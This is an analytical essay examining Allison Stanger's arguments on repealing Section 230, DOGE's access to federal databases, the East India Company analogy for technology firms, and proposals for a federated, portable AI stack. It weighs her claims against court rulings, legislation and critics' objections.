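Stanger accepted that reforming Section 230 might once have been enough, but generative AI changed her mind. She thought it would automate disinformation and spread it faster than any regulator could respond. Her testimony warned that holding the 2024 elections with Section 230 intact would put a weapon in the hands of America's enemies. Her evidence was mostly about what AI could do. For example, when Meta gave selected users its LLaMA model in 2023, someone posted it on 4chan within days, and anyone could then run it on a laptop.

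The 2024 elections did not bear out the warning. On the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Toward a Better Internet* blog, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes. They found no intent to deceive in half of them and judged that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the election-related misinformation its fact-checkers identified that year. Neither finding settles what today's far more capable systems can do, and Meta was judging its own platforms, but the findings do remove the urgency on which the argument depended.

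Her other AI argument concerns training data. Some people had suggested that AI companies need Section 230 to train models on other people's material without legal risk. Stanger answered that a model is only as good as its data, and that a society whose platforms reward vitriol will produce poor data and eventually poor AI. She gave no measurements to support this reasoning. The suggestion she was answering misreads the law, since Section 230 has never covered copyright claims.

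An experiment published in October 2025 supports part of Stanger's reasoning. Xing and colleagues further trained small language models on short, popular posts from X, and the models' scores on reasoning tests fell as the share of such posts rose. However, developers can filter out bad data, buy good data and generate more with other models. AI has improved greatly since 2024 with Section 230 in force, so poor online debate has not yet held it back in the way Stanger feared.

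### The objections and her replies

Cox and Wyden argued in the Wall Street Journal in May 2024 that repeal would expose every website with user comments, even a local restaurant's, to ruinous claims. Techdirt's *The Plan To Sunset Section 230 Is About A Rogue Congress* (2024) adds that a site might well win its case, but winning would cost too much. Inserra cites an estimate that getting a case dismissed at the start usually costs $15,000 to $40,000, while a full lawsuit can cost hundreds of thousands, sums that Google can afford but a hobbyist's forum cannot.

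Stanger replied that small sites could use AI to moderate, and might find it easier than large platforms do. She also wanted any repeal to include a standard of reasonable efforts and protection against "gotcha" litigation. She thought Wikipedia fairly safe because human editors with First Amendment rights write it and nothing in it is built to go viral. Lanier, Stanger and Tang gave much the same answer in *Sunset and Renew* to the writer Cory Doctorow, who had raised the danger to small providers and non-profits. AI moderation is now cheap enough to make part of this reply plausible. But software cannot tell from the text alone whether a dentist overcharged a patient, and whether a site made "reasonable" efforts is the sort of question that takes a long lawsuit to answer.

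Critics also expect companies to delete too much for fear of lawsuits. Inserra's best evidence is FOSTA, a 2018 law that removed Section 230's protection for some content related to prostitution and sex trafficking. Platforms responded by deleting sex education and the safety warnings that sex workers gave one another, and some sites closed. Stanger answers that users could sue for breach of contract if a company censored them for political reasons. But they would seldom win, because the companies write the contracts. Meta's terms, for example, reserve wide discretion to remove posts and promise users very little.

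A related worry is that gay teenagers, people with rare illnesses and others who find one another online would lose their meeting places. Stanger wrote that there must be better places for them than huge platforms where trolls attack anyone unusual. She may be right, but the better places are often small forums, which are the least able to afford a lawsuit.

The objection closest to her own position came from a commission convened by Lee Bollinger and Geoffrey Stone, two First Amendment scholars who also edited the *Daedalus* issue containing her essay. In 2022 the commission said repeal would do more harm than the problems it was meant to solve. It proposed that platforms keep their immunity only if they joined a self-regulatory body under a new federal agency. Stanger called this reasonable for its time but thought that AI would now produce an "avalanche" of falsehood too great for an agency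 to oversee. Judges hear one case at a time, so they would surely handle that volume even less well.

### What repeal would not change

Repealing Section 230 would remove a defence without making any speech illegal. Most hateful speech is lawful in the United States, and so are most falsehoods about vaccines or elections, as long as they don't defame anyone or amount to fraud. After repeal, a platform that promoted such speech would face no more liability than a newspaper that printed it.

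Claims against platforms over terrorist content can fail even without Section 230. *Policy 101*, a primer by Stanger, Nazir and Hubbard for Harvard's Allen Lab, lists *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023) among the cases in which platforms escaped liability although their algorithms had promoted terrorist content. The Supreme Court did not decide that case on Section 230. It held in the companion case, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, that failing to remove Islamic State posts did not amount to aiding an attack, and the families in *Gonzalez* had made essentially the same claim.

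Stanger also predicted in her testimony that moderation would become simpler after repeal, because companies "need only uphold the First Amendment". But the First Amendment does not require companies to carry anyone's speech. If they adopted it as their standard anyway, they would have to leave up most of the harassment she wants them to curb, and a knitting forum, in Masnick's example, could no longer ban politics.

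Congress could not easily impose that standard either. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (July 2024), which concerned Texas and Florida laws against biased moderation, the Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts. But Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that the choices that shape a platform's main feed are protected expression, and that Texas could not interfere with them merely because it wanted a different mix of messages. Stanger had hoped that the courts would develop First Amendment law for platforms, but when they began to, they gave the rights to the companies.

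### Repeal and renew

By October 2024 Stanger had changed her proposal, writing with Lanier and Audrey Tang that repeal alone was "insufficient" and that Congress should pass a replacement at the same time. Under "repeal and renew", users' own speech would stay protected, but companies would lose their protection for algorithmic amplification, the spread a post gets from being promoted by a recommender. Stanger, Nazir and Hubbard added that users should be able to take their data and contacts to a rival service, and that governments should invest in online services not run for profit.

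Suppose a man with 40 followers falsely posts that a named baker puts rat poison in her bread, and a recommender algorithm shows the post to two million people.

As most courts read current law, the baker can sue the man, who may be anonymous or penniless. But a court will dismiss her claim against the platform, even if she reported the post and nobody acted.

After full repeal she could sue the platform, and the court would have to decide whether it resembled CompuServe or Prodigy. A platform like CompuServe would be liable only once it knew or should have known about the libel, so it would probably delete the post as soon as she complained. It would probably do the same if the bread really were poisoned, because one post is not worth the cost of an investigation.

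Under repeal and renew, the platform would not be liable for leaving the post where the 40 followers could see it, but it might be liable for promoting it to the other two million readers. The baker would still have to prove that the claim was false and that the platform was at fault, which is hard when software promoted the post before any employee had read it. Once she complained, the platform could stop recommending the post. If the warning about the bread were true, it would stay online, but hardly anyone would see it.

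This improves on full repeal because it protects hobby forums and Wikipedia, and because a mistaken complaint reduces a post's reach instead of getting it removed. But amplification is hard to define. Search engines also rank what other people write, and many feeds mix predictions of what will hold a user's attention with judgments about quality. Lanier and colleagues think the definition is easy, because companies openly advertise and sell curation for engagement. *Moody* leaves some room for a law on amplification, since Kagan expressly did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no standards of the company's own. Lanier and colleagues also want to hold companies liable for "reckless" speech that causes demonstrable harm. Unless that means existing wrongs such as defamation, it would require the kind of new exception to the First Amendment that the Supreme Court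 refused to create in *Stevens*.

### Congress stalls and the courts move

The draft bill that Stanger endorsed in *Daedalus* came from Cathy McMorris Rodgers and Frank Pallone, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House committee that had heard her testimony. It would have ended Section 230 on 31 December 2025, but Congress never passed it. In March 2025 the *Columbia Journalism Review* described a plan by Senators Lindsey Graham and Dick Durbin to set a new end date of 1 January 2027, mainly to force technology companies to negotiate. That effort did not end Section 230 either.

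Narrower measures have done better. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a victim's report. The bill closest to the repeal-and-renew approach is the Algorithm Accountability Act, which Senators John Curtis and Mark Kelly introduced in November 2025. It would make large platforms liable when their recommender algorithms foreseeably cause injury or death. The House passed a children's online safety bill in June 2026, but Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reported that a competing Senate measure stood in its way. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reported that in November senators still hoped to attach online safety legislation to the annual defence bill.

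Courts have done more than Congress to change how Section 230 applies. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (August 2024), a federal appeals court considered the death of a ten-year-old girl who had tried a choking "challenge" that TikTok recommended to her. The judges reasoned from *Moody* that if a platform's recommendations are its own expression, Section 230 does not protect them, because it covers only information from someone else. In Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, the states this court covers, the baker could already make much of the argument that repeal and renew would give her. Inserra objects that the danger came from a user's video, and that the court's logic would make platforms liable for sorting content in any way.

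Other plaintiffs avoid Section 230 by suing over a product's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed and appeared to reward fast driving. Plaintiffs in thousands of suits now argue that social media companies designed their products to be addictive, and by March 2026 some had won verdicts against Meta.

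In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled in *California v. Meta* that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. A company that fails to get a case dismissed under Section 230 must now usually go through the whole lawsuit before it can appeal. The ruling let 2,400 addiction suits proceed, according to Stanciuc's *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (2026), or more than 3,000, according to Masnick's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (Techdirt, 2026). Four states were due to take Meta to trial eight days after the ruling, seeking $1.4 trillion.

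In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Cope (2026) warned that the ruling would hurt small services as well as large ones. Masnick thinks the court removed most of the law's value. That seems too strong, because trial judges can still dismiss weak cases at the start. But even without repeal, plaintiffs are now getting some of the accountability Stanger wanted, mainly through negligence and product liability law, whereas she had looked to the First Amendment.

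### Does Section 230 cover chatbots?

Stanger's case for full repeal over reform rested on generative AI, yet Section 230 may not protect what a chatbot writes. The law covers information from "another" provider, and a chatbot composes its own sentences. Wyden and Cox (2023), who wrote Section 230, called AI "uncharted territory", and both have said that the law does not apply to generative AI. Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar remark during the argument in *Gonzalez*. The counterargument is that a chatbot's answers derive from text other people wrote, as do the snippets in Google's search results, which an appeals court has held that Section 230 protects. Inserra finds that comparison logical but expects many judges to reject it, so he suggests that AI companies may need their own protective law.

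In 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI, whose chatbot her 14-year-old son had used intensively before he killed himself. The company relied on the First Amendment instead of Section 230, so the case did not settle whether Section 230 covers chatbot output. In May 2025 the judge let the case proceed and declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. If courts keep letting such cases proceed, repealing Section 230 would add little to chatbot makers' liability. Repeal would matter more when someone posts AI-generated text or video on a platform, because Section 230 protects the platform just as it does when a person wrote the post.

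## Technology companies as unelected rulers: Stanger's argument since 2025

Stanger's campaign against Section 230 concerned companies that host what other people post. In February 2025 she began to write mainly about companies that build AI, and especially about Elon Musk, who controlled one of them, xAI, while working for the federal government. President Trump had created DOGE by executive order on 20 January. According to GAO's *DOGE* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the order required agency heads to give DOGE's central staff full and prompt access to all unclassified records and computer systems.

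### Government records and AI companies

In *Efficiency − or empire?* (Stanger, 2025), Stanger warned that Musk could weaken the agencies that regulate Tesla and SpaceX, and that read access to federal databases was enough for his staff to copy them. A month later, *DOGE threat* (Stanger, 2025) explained what an AI company would gain from the copies. Chatbots learn largely from what people say on the public internet, whereas government databases record what people did and what happened next. Medicare has records of treatments and their outcomes, and the Treasury has records of tax payments, benefits and payments to contractors. These records track whole populations for decades, including people who never go online. Stanger thought that a company with exclusive use of them could forecast markets, sell predictions to insurers, make cities dependent on its software and influence elections, even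 with the names removed from the data.

Stanger called this advantage "almost insurmountable", which is probably too strong. Medicare records may show that patients who had an operation died sooner than those who did not, but the patients who had it may have been sicker to begin with, and more data does not remove that problem. Payment records would also do little to improve a chatbot's writing or programming. Some of the danger does not depend on advanced AI, since a contractor who can see what the government pays its rivals can underbid them.

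DOGE did get into the databases. Its staff could read the Treasury systems that pay out trillions of dollars, and the Ash Center reports that at least one of them was temporarily able to edit the data. In January 2026 the Justice Department admitted that DOGE staff had shared Social Security data through an outside server that the Social Security Administration had not approved, as Luhby and Sneed (2026) reported in *DOGE shared Social Security data to unauthorized server, according to court filing*. The agency could not establish what they had shared or whether the server still held it. Michigan Public's *The Trump administration admits even more ways DOGE accessed sensitive personal data* (2026) adds that a DOGE team member sent the Department of Homeland Security an encrypted file with the names and addresses of about 1,000 people, and that Social Security officials have been unable to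 open the file.

DOGE staff and a political advocacy group had discussed matching Social Security data with state voter rolls, according to the same court filing, as reported in *Government investigating new claims DOGE misused Social Security data* on Rep. Larson's website. The Social Security Administration had seen no evidence that the group received any data, AARP reports. The GAO later reviewed six agencies and could not determine the full extent of DOGE's access. Agencies withheld records, and two disputed the GAO's authority to investigate, as DiMolfetta (2026) described in *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*.

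None of this shows that federal records reached xAI, and the White House denied that Musk's AI models were learning from them. Stanger pointed out that some DOGE staff also worked for Musk's companies, so they had an opportunity to share the data, and that xAI's chatbot Grok did not clearly deny having used it. Grok's answer is worthless as evidence because chatbots cannot reliably report what they were trained on. The security expert Bruce Schneier told a House committee, in *Testimony to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform* (2025), that DOGE had taken data partly to train AI systems. This is closer to what Stanger feared, but training an AI system for use inside an agency is different from training Grok. The transfer the government has admitted in most detail was from one department to another.

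Stanger also saw a "coordinated strategy" to put America's money and economic policy in private hands, citing Trump's own cryptocurrency and the similarity between DOGE's name and that of the cryptocurrency Dogecoin. The similar name is weak evidence. Social Security insiders described DOGE to ProPublica's Eli Hager as much less organised than that. In Hager's *The Untold Saga of What Happened When DOGE Stormed Social Security* (2025), the agency's former acting chief, Leland Dudek, recalls people who "didn't know what they were doing". Such people could still leak data, but they are unlikely to have been carrying out a plan to take over the currency.

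### The AI Raj

In *The AI Raj*, a September 2025 essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Stanger places DOGE in a longer history. "Raj" is the common name for British rule in India. Queen Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company on 31 December 1600 to trade in the Indian Ocean. The Company gained the right to mint coins for the Crown in 1677, and by 1765 it controlled tax collection in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, home to about 20 million people. Stanger argues that technology companies are repeating this pattern in months instead of centuries, as each gain in efficiency becomes the excuse for handing over more authority.

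Two of the three routes to control that Stanger describes are information and critical infrastructure. The first involves companies such as Meta deciding what the public sees, which was the subject of her work on Section 230. The second includes undersea cables and Starlink, Musk's satellite internet service. In 2022, Musk limited Ukraine's military operations by refusing to switch on Starlink near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships.

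The remaining route is cryptocurrency. Stanger discusses World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, and the GENIUS Act of 2025, which regulates stablecoins (digital tokens tied to the value of an ordinary currency). StratNews Global's *India's Second Colonization* reports her complaint that the Act exempts key political figures from conflict-of-interest rules. That is a serious charge of corruption, but it does not show that money is escaping state control. A dollar stablecoin is worth a dollar only because its issuer holds dollars or American government debt, and the Act requires issuers to hold such reserves. The threat to monetary independence is greater in countries like India, where people might start using dollar tokens instead of rupees.

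In Stanger's account, speed makes all three routes dangerous. In The Jackpot's extracts from *The AI Raj*, she contrasts a congressional inquiry, which takes months or years, with a software update, which takes a night. Courts can act faster than Congress. A federal judge restricted DOGE's access to Treasury data within three weeks of DOGE's creation. But at Social Security, DOGE staff kept access to some data even after a judge had temporarily blocked it.

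### Armies, territory and a charter

The comparison with the East India Company is weakest on the use of force. The Company ruled by force, while Meta can close an account but cannot collect a tax or put anyone in prison. According to Inkstick's *The Company and the State*, the Company could call on the Royal Navy from the start, and by 1661 it could also raise its own ships and soldiers and decide on war and peace. Stanger writes that the change from trade to government was so gradual that few people at the time noticed. But the Company won control of Bengal through war, with major battles in 1757 and 1764. In *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (2022), which draws on records of 16,740 meetings of the Company's managers and shareholders, Srivastava also connects the Company's changing claim to authority with its growth through wars.

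LSE's *Book Review* (2022) of Vili Lehdonvirta's *Cloud Empires*, a book that also likens platforms to states, notes that a state governs a territory while a platform has power over its users wherever they are. A farmer in Bengal had to leave home to escape the East India Company, whereas someone who dislikes Facebook can leave it without moving, although this is harder for a business whose customers are all there.

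The Company also held its powers under a royal charter. Trump's executive order gave DOGE a similar basis, but that means the government was lending out its own power and could take it back. Musk left the government at the end of May 2025, yet *The AI Raj*, which appeared months later, still listed access to federal databases among the things he controlled. DOGE's temporary organisation ended on 4 July 2026, as the order required, though some of its staff had moved into permanent government jobs.

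William Dalrymple, a historian who has written four books about the Company, makes the same comparison but draws a more hopeful lesson. According to Common Dreams, he says that the tools for breaking up corporate power "still exist" and that governments lack the nerve to use them. Parliament eventually used its power over the Company to abolish its rule in 1858. But the Company's powers passed to the British government, so Indians still had no vote. Similarly, if Washington took firm control of American AI companies, a user in Delhi would have no more say than before. Stanger's comparison fits foreigners better than the American citizens she mostly writes about.

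### Digital sovereigns

Stanger calls companies with this kind of power "digital sovereigns". The abstract of *Who Elected Big Tech?*, her December 2025 lecture for Harvard's Weatherhead Center, describes them as having quasi-governmental power over speech, commerce and civic life without a government's constitutional obligations. It also uses her term "First Amendment mismatch" for the familiar gap between what the amendment forbids governments to do and what it lets companies' algorithms do. Yale law professor Jack Balkin had described the same gap in *Free Speech Versus the First Amendment* (2023). He predicted that where the speech interests of companies and users conflict, First Amendment rights would mostly benefit the companies. The Supreme Court's reasoning in *Moody* (2024) fits his prediction.

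Anderson's term "private government" describes these companies better than "sovereign", which is an exaggeration if it means an authority with nobody above it. A private government can treat the people under it arbitrarily while still answering to a state, and these companies pay fines and obey court orders.

The lecture sets out two possible futures, "dominarchy" and "democratic renovation". The abstract defines neither term, but the context suggests that dominarchy means rule by companies that the public cannot hold to account. The Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems where Stanger is an external professor, once gave 2026 as the publication date of her book, which shares the lecture's title. Booksellers now list *Who Elected Big Tech?*, subtitled *How Your Phone Hijacked the Constitution*, for June 2027. The publisher says the book traces the legal origins of platforms'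 power and the development of content moderation, and calls for more than "regulatory tweaking".

### The AI stack as a constitution

An AI stack is everything an AI service is built from, including the chips and data centres, the model that runs on them and the software through which people use it. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Stanger, 2026) appeared in the Bulletin in September. Stanger does not go through every layer, but she argues that a leading lab holds three kinds of control at once:

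- It trains the model, and so shapes what the model can do.
- It owns the infrastructure, and so controls where the model runs.
- It writes the terms of access, and so decides who may use the model and on what conditions. It can change these terms whenever it likes.

The design also determines whether a user can leave. After months of conversations and corrections, an AI system is more useful to its user than a new one would be, and Stanger says the user cannot take this history to a competitor.

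She calls the design a constitution because it distributes power and because people will live with it long after its makers have gone. Her 2021 slides, *Digital Humanism and Democracy in Geopolitical Context*, had already quoted the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's slogan "code is law". A constitution in this sense differs from the "constitution" that Anthropic wrote to guide the behaviour of its chatbot Claude. The historian Jill Lepore, in The New Yorker's *Does A.I. Need a Constitution?* (2026), treated that document as a transfer of public responsibility to private firms. Stanger would still object to it if every precept in it were excellent, because Anthropic could still rewrite it alone.

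The claim of total control is overstated. Stanger herself mentions a lab that has promised to buy $250 billion of services from one cloud provider, which suggests that it doesn't own all its infrastructure. ChatGPT users can download their conversations, though a rival's system may not make good use of them. People can also run models with public weights on their own machines. Stanger responds that a local AI agent still serves its vendor if the vendor writes its permissions. This applies to a locked product, but much less to a model that its owner can modify.

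### Four promises and a library

Stanger wants a design with four features. Tiering would require people to prove who and where they are before using dangerous capabilities, such as help with making a pathogen, but leave ordinary uses open to all. Privacy protections would let operators prove what software their machines run without seeing what users do, as Apple already does with its Private Cloud Compute service. Federation would replace one central company with many local operators connected by open protocols. Portability would let users take their history to another provider, as they take a phone number to a new carrier. She thinks portability matters most, because being able to leave makes a person "a citizen" rather than "a subject".

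The basic unit would be a Kami, an idea from Audrey Tang and the Oxford researcher Caroline Emmer de Albuquerque Green. A Kami is a small AI system that serves one community. Its computing power is capped, and it shuts down on a set date unless the community renews it. In Stanger's example, a county historical society runs one on its deeds, newspapers and taped interviews. A woman tracing her grandmother's farm gets answers that cite the box and folder, and when she notices a misdated photograph, her correction goes into the archive.

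This would be a good service, but it would leave the labs with most of their power. A historical society cannot train a strong model from scratch, so it would probably adapt one that a large company had trained. Tiering also conflicts with federation. An owner who can modify a model on her own computer can remove its identity check, so the most dangerous capabilities would have to stay on servers that someone else controls. And it would take a law, not a federation of libraries, to make OpenAI hand over a user's history to a competitor.

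Stanger says that these practices already run "at state scale" in Taiwan. Her evidence is about public consultation. In Taiwan's 2024 deliberation, 447 citizens discussed deepfake scam advertisements. Support for compulsory algorithmic transparency fell by 27.5 points after they weighed the tradeoffs, while nearly nine in ten backed making platforms detect and label AI-generated content. The government then put some of their concerns into law. In Warren County, Kentucky, nearly 8,000 residents used similar software to propose and vote on ideas for the county's future. Both cases suggest that ordinary people can deal with complicated questions, but neither involved a federated AI system. The working Kami that Tang (2026) describes is a single small computer that Tang and a collaborator look after, and Tang used it on a plane without internet.

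Stanger estimates that her plan would cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years for the first 100 to 150 institutions, or about $10 million each. The full system would cost $50 billion to $75 billion over five years. She compares this with the $700 billion that the largest cloud companies are expected to spend in 2026. Her plan would cost $10 billion to $15 billion a year, which is at most about 2 percent of that sum but roughly as much as all American public libraries now spend in total.

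Stanger prefers civil society for the job because she trusts neither the industry nor current federal arrangements to do it. An executive order of June 2026 lets labs volunteer to give the government up to 30 days of early access to their strongest models, but the tests used to decide which models qualify are classified. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator. Stanger replies that Facebook's Oversight Board could not stop Mark Zuckerberg from rewriting the platform's speech rules in January 2025 without consulting it. But Facebook created its board voluntarily, whereas the law requires most American brokers to belong to FINRA, and a government commission approves FINRA's rules. Her better objection is that a model could pass every safety test and still reach the public through a service that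 nobody can leave or influence.

She rejects universities as founders because they depend on the labs for computing power and research credits, though she writes that she "once thought" universities should lead. Microsoft had been one of the funders of her own Harvard network.

### A complex system without a model

Stanger's work at the Santa Fe Institute offers another way to explain how companies could acquire power that nobody planned to give them. She edited *Complexity Economics* (2020) with the economists W. Brian Arthur and Eric Beinhocker. According to Terna's review, the book collects talks and panel discussions from a 2019 symposium, with new introductions. Complexity economists study how many individual decisions produce large patterns, which in turn change people's later decisions.

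In her later Santa Fe colloquium, Stanger applied this to technology companies, which compete in markets, govern online spaces and build the algorithms that shape debate. She described the three roles as parts of one complex adaptive system. Suppose one platform promotes angrier posts and gains users. Its rivals copy it to keep up, public debate gets worse, and each company has to write more rules about speech, although none of them set out to govern anyone.

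This is an analogy, not yet a model. The colloquium's abstract specifies no variables or rules for how companies or users respond to one another, so it makes no testable prediction. A model might predict, for example, whether splitting Meta into five companies would calm public debate or intensify the race for attention. If competition drives the harm, antitrust law alone could increase it.

### Did the companies come to want power?

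In her 2021 chapter on Zuboff, Stanger wrote that technology companies "don't want the political power" they had gained, and that this power was not imperial because they did not wield it through Washington. In June 2021 she was already telling a Vienna seminar that the companies had strong incentives to engage in politics, since their customers and employees expected them to oppose injustice. But in *Big Tech's Rise to Political Power* (Naudet, 2022), she still described a "governance vacuum" that the companies did not want, and cited Facebook's advertisements asking for regulation. By December 2025 she was speaking of a constitutional crisis, "not merely a regulatory vacuum".

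Musk's move into government is the obvious reason for the change. He wielded power through Washington, so he met the test Stanger had set in 2021. That justifies a new view of Musk, but it is little evidence of what Google or Anthropic intends. Stanger doesn't mention her earlier view in her two DOGE articles or her 2026 article, although in the 2026 article she admits that she changed her mind about universities.

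Motive matters less in Stanger's 2026 article. She now says that a world dominated by a few labs is "authoritarian in structure regardless of the intentions" of the people who run them. When Anthropic withheld its most capable model in April 2026 and offered it to about 50 vetted partners, she allowed that this may have been responsible but objected that one company had made the decision alone. This position is stronger than the claim about a coordinated strategy because it does not require proof of anyone's motives. It is also compatible with her 2021 view that the companies gained power by accident.

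Other writers attribute this power to individuals. Julie Cohen, a law professor at Georgetown, argues in *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia* (2025) that theories of digital power neglect a small group of extremely rich men who shape technology to suit their beliefs. Atal, Taggart and colleagues (2025), in *Oligarchic sovereignty*, likewise stress the personal wealth of Musk, Jeff Bezos, Peter Thiel and Zuckerberg. This focus on individuals explains DOGE better than Stanger's theory does. Musk got his position through his wealth and his alliance with Trump. Portable chat histories and library Kamis would not have kept him out of the Treasury, though rules on campaign money and conflicts of interest might have.

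### Markets and governments as checks

Free-market critics see government as the larger danger. The James Madison Institute's *The free digital world in danger but not yet lost* argues that American innovators thrived when politicians left them alone, and that new laws on social media and AI threaten free speech. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Democracy in Artificial Intelligence* objects to democratic control itself, arguing that a majority vote gives everyone the same answer, while markets, churches and families let people who disagree live differently.

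DOGE provides some of the best evidence for these critics, because a president opened the databases. The secret testing rules for AI models also show that government control can be hidden from the public. But competition restrains a company only if its customers can leave, and the citizens whose tax records DOGE read could not leave because they were never customers.

Stanger is closer to these critics than her talk of sovereigns suggests. Portability would make AI companies compete harder, and she wants the groups that govern AI to include congregations and union locals, which belong to the civil society that the Alliance wants to protect. They disagree about whether to compel companies to offer portability. Companies that profit from keeping users have little reason to make leaving easy, and American phone companies let customers keep their numbers when they switched carriers only after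 Congress and regulators required it.
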